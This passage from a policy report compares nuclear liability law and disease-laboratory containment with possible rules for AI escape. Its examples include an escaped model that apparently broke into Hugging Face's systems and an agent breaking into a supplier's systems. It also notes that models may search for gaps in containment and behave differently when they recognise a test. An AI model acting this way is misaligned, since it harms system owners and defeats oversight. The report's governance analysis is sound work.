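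The experts' doubts are more convincing for break-ins than for injuries. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the family would have a claim under ordinary negligence law, though it might be hard to prove. A company whose systems a model entered without damaging anything would have a much weaker legal basis for a claim. Existing law also helps victims only if someone sues for compensation. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue for now, LASST is not asking for damages, and California is seeking fines and profits for the state. Even if OpenAI loses both cases, it may not have to pay its victim anything.

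## Liability and containment rules for nuclear plants and disease laboratories

In 1957 Congress decided who would pay for an American nuclear accident, a few months before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened. Governments have also spent decades regulating laboratories that keep dangerous viruses. Several writers want to adapt one or both sets of rules to AI.

### How nuclear law pays for an accident

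Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The money comes in layers, shown here with the 2025 figures.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
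|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, at about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

If damages exceed the total, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether victims get further compensation. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. An owner in Arizona would have to help pay for a meltdown in Pennsylvania, so each company has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

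The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to the most claims so far. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was well within the first layer of insurance.

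Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which also make the operator strictly liable and require it to carry insurance. Both conventions send all claims from an accident to the courts of one country and let governments limit the operator's total liability. The revised Paris Convention requires that limit to be at least €700 million. Under these conventions, victims can generally sue only the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. In the United States, they can sue the supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the claim. The United States has joined a third treaty, under which member countries add to one another's compensation funds, but the treaty would currently add only about $57 million after an American accident.

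Price-Anderson also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm by third parties, and argue that AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. The comparison works well for a developer whose badly guarded weights are stolen, but less well for one whose customers misuse a model, because a nuclear plant does not sell its fuel to the public.

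### The bargain and the charge of subsidy

The Price-Anderson Act capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, because electricity companies and reactor suppliers were unwilling to invest without a known limit. In return, the public got a reliable source of compensation.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares it some of the damages from the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation and harm to the public exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion for Congress or the victims to cover. Supporters reply that the system has cost taxpayers little and that no accident has yet exhausted the first layer, but this record is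 weak evidence about accidents that might happen once in several decades.

Japanese law made the Fukushima plant's operator liable without limit, but the company could not pay, and the government had to step in. Abolishing a liability cap therefore does not ensure that a company pays for all the damage. However, the critics are right that the American cap protects some companies from losses they could afford, since several reactor owners are worth far more than $16 billion.

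### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court might order. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Liability therefore gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk.

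Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected loss by $500 million but save the company only $50 million, so the company would not buy it, even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance could change that. If the law required $50 billion of cover and the premium equalled the expected payout, the precaution would cut the premium from $500 million to $250 million, giving the company good reason to buy it.

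Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer notices them and lowers the premium. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that the American government did not reward precautions this way when it charged nuclear plants for its own guarantees. It set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

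### Trout's proposal for AI

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for a company developing AI insurance, has made the most detailed proposal on the nuclear model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make the developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the use of weapons of mass destruction or an attack on critical infrastructure. For these events, liability would be:

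1. Strict, leaving the developer few defences.
2. Exclusive, so that only the developer is liable to victims.
3. Limited, with a cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

Developers would also have to carry insurance. Trout thinks the companies that race furthest ahead are probably those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would give them a definite bill before anything went wrong. He defends the cap by arguing that insurers would otherwise charge prohibitive premiums. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less.

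Making one party liable helps victims, who would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. But nuclear law puts liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the one that designed it, whereas Trout would put liability on the designer of the model. The two rules give the same result when a developer tests its own model. If the retailer's ordering agent breaks into a supplier's systems, however, the nuclear rule taken literally would make the retailer pay. Trout prefers the developer because it can usually prevent harm more cheaply as models become more autonomous, which is a good reason but does not come from nuclear law. Making only the developer liable would also protect a careless retailer, unless the developer or its insurer could recover some of the money from it.

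The definition would also cause disputes. The Hugging Face break-in was not catastrophic, so Trout's rule would apply only if it could easily have been. Insurers can't set a premium until that boundary is clear.

Other proposals copy the layered structure of nuclear insurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, recommends compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses, and government support for the largest ones. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would share any liability that one of them could not pay, which would encourage them to monitor one another. An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers each promised $158 million, the pool would total $790 million, and reaching $15 billion would require $3 billion from each. A disaster that frightened investors might also leave all five short of money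 when victims needed it.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Together with Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, the article suggests that this is most likely when:

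1. Developers would otherwise take too little care, for example because they are racing one another or could not pay for a disaster.
2. The insurer knowingly covers catastrophes, which give it a strong reason to inspect its customers.
3. It covers most of the industry, so that it benefits from safety research that helps every developer.
4. It is independent of any one developer, unlike a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
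5. The law requires disclosure and makes clear who must pay. Insurers' lawyers have sometimes kept investigators' findings about a cyberattack from the company that suffered it, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards and have developers review one another's incidents. The nuclear industry has a mutual whose members must join a separate body that inspects their plants. When a utility's top executives ignored warnings, that body once forced them out by taking the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator. OpenAI could have benefited from a similar body when it decided to restart its tests in July.

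Trout's employer could profit from a larger AI insurance market, though it did not fund this research. The current market is far from meeting his conditions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) says that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and that more than 60 American insurers filed this year to exclude AI from policies. Allen explains that insurers know too little about how customers use AI, and that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some policies explicitly cover AI losses and others exclude them, while older policies may cover them unintentionally.

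Allen wants the government to support insurers against catastrophic AI losses, as it has done for terrorism since the attacks of 2001. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how, under the terrorism programme, the Treasury each year sets out a detailed hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. This exercise is also worth copying, because asking about an escaped model would at least show which insurers had considered that risk.

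### Containment levels in disease laboratories

Nuclear liability law deals mostly with money, whereas the rules for disease laboratories are mostly meant to keep microbes from escaping. American health agencies describe four biosafety levels for these laboratories.

| Level | Example | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary benches, hand washing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
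| 3 | Tuberculosis | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Ebola | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, treatment of all waste |

The containment level depends on the work as well as the microbe, since growing large volumes is riskier than testing a small sample. Laboratories usually handle a poorly understood microbe at a cautious level and relax the rules once they know more. The level also depends on who or what could be harmed. The foot-and-mouth virus hardly ever infects people, but British rules put it in the highest category for animal diseases because it could devastate farming.

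The American biosafety levels are guidance, but a laboratory must register with the government before holding any of the most dangerous microbes. In Britain, a laboratory needs a licence to keep foot-and-mouth virus. So in both countries, a laboratory must satisfy an outside authority before such work starts.

In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system, but it wrote the levels itself and decided which one applied to each model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American government agencies set the levels and the safeguards for each, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. Such a system would help most if untested models started at a strict level, unlike OpenAI's unrated research model.

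### The leaking drain at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. Laboratories had kept the strain since an outbreak in 1967, and two organisations at Pirbright were using it. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, worked with tiny amounts, while the company Merial grew thousands of litres to make vaccines.

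The institute and Merial sent waste through the same drains to a final treatment plant run by the institute. Merial treated its waste first, but live virus could survive this treatment, so the drains were part of the containment. They were old and cracked, and tree roots had grown into them. Government investigators concluded that virus had probably leaked into the soil during heavy rain, and that builders' vehicles had then carried contaminated mud out past the farm.

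People on the site had worried about the pipes for years. An independent review led by Professor Brian Spratt found that the institute, Merial and the agriculture department had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. The department also had conflicting roles, because it licensed the laboratories and was a major customer for their work. A later review recommended moving regulation to the safety agency that had investigated the escape.

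The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry up to £100 million. In November, soon after Merial received permission to resume production, a faulty valve probably let live virus into the drains again, but this time the treatment system stopped it from getting out.

Each organisation managed its own work, and the weakness was in the part they shared. The open connection between Anthropic and Irregular was a weakness of the same kind. A licence for a dangerous test should therefore cover the whole route by which something could escape, and name one party that must stop the work if any part of that route is unsafe. Kierans and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in Japan, where the governance of nuclear power before the Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient facts.

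### Who could recover for an escaped virus

An earlier outbreak near Pirbright led to *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966). The court assumed that the institute had carelessly let the virus escape and infect nearby cattle. The authorities closed the local markets, so a firm of auctioneers lost business. The judge held that the institute owed a duty of care to the owners of cattle that might catch the disease, but not to the auctioneers, even though their loss was foreseeable. Almost everyone in a farming area can foreseeably lose money in an outbreak.

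After the 2007 escape, a group of farmers sued the institute, Merial and the agriculture department in *D Pride and Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009). Their animals had never caught the disease, but a ban on moving livestock had stopped the farmers from selling them at the right time. The judge followed *Weller* and dismissed the claims without a full trial. The farmers' claim under the strict liability rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* also failed.

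Suppose an escaped model corrupts a payroll company's records, and the company's customers cannot pay their staff for a week. If the court accepts that the company's data is property, the company is like a farmer with sick cattle. Its customers are like the auctioneers and would probably recover nothing.

The insurers at Three Mile Island were more generous, since they paid for lost wages and settled a claim for local residents' economic losses. A scheme with a maximum payout can cover such people, because the main reason for excluding them is the fear of unlimited liability. This is a better argument for a cap than the need to attract investment, since AI developers already attract plenty without one.

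### Where the comparisons fail

Engineers can work out which filters and temperatures will contain a virus and rely on them for years, because a virus can leak through a cracked pipe but cannot search for another way out. An AI model may search for a flaw that the inspectors missed, and the next model may be better at finding one. Regulators could still require a strict level of containment for AI, but they would have to keep testing the barriers by trying to break through them, or have other models do it.

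Reactor failures are also easier to estimate than AI escapes. Trout reports that in the 1970s, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. At those rates, today's 95 reactors would have one about every four years or every 210 years, respectively. Trout says the insurers' figure proved roughly right. A reactor can run for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months, so last year's escapes may be of little use in estimating next year's risk.

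Trout answers that developers can test a model's behaviour much more cheaply than anyone can test a reactor accident. Such tests help, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. He also points out that imprecise prices can still discourage risky activity. An insurer that charged for every 10,000 hacking tests would give the developer a reason to run fewer, even if the insurer could not estimate the chance of an escape precisely.

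The hardest difference to overcome is that nobody can recall a copied model. A damaged reactor stays where it is. A virus copies itself, but officials can find and kill infected animals, and they ended the 2007 outbreak within months. Copies of stolen weights show no visible signs like those of an infection, and criminals in several countries could use them for years. If 100 attacks follow a single theft, a court would have to decide whether the liability cap applies once or 100 times. It might also be unclear where the accident happened. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, warns that countries differ in how they compensate victims and in how well their courts and insurance markets work. The nuclear treaties' rule that one court handles each accident would be useful, but governments would have to agree on how to choose the court.

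| Borrowed rule | Does it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| One party pays without proof of fault | Yes, when a developer runs its own test. For products, the law must choose between the developer and the operator. |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if the insurer is independent and can inspect the developer. |
| A pool of companies | Partly, because there are few developers and one disaster could weaken them all. |
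| Approval before work starts | Yes, with strict containment for untested models. |
| A fixed set of barriers for each level | No, because a model can search for ways around them. |
| One licence for shared facilities | Yes, if it covers outside testers and their connections. |
| Tracking down and destroying what escaped | Only while the developer still controls every copy. |
| A cap on liability | Only in return for compulsory insurance and inspection. |

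The cap needs the most caution because, if the government promises to pay for losses above it, taxpayers take on part of a private company's risk. Tran questions whether that is justified for a technology that does not clearly serve the public as vaccines do. Kierans and colleagues see caps as a way to reward developers that adopt rigorous safety standards, with certification by a federal body. A developer that refused inspection or hid an earlier escape should then lose the cap. The leading developers do not need a cap for incidents like those of 2026.
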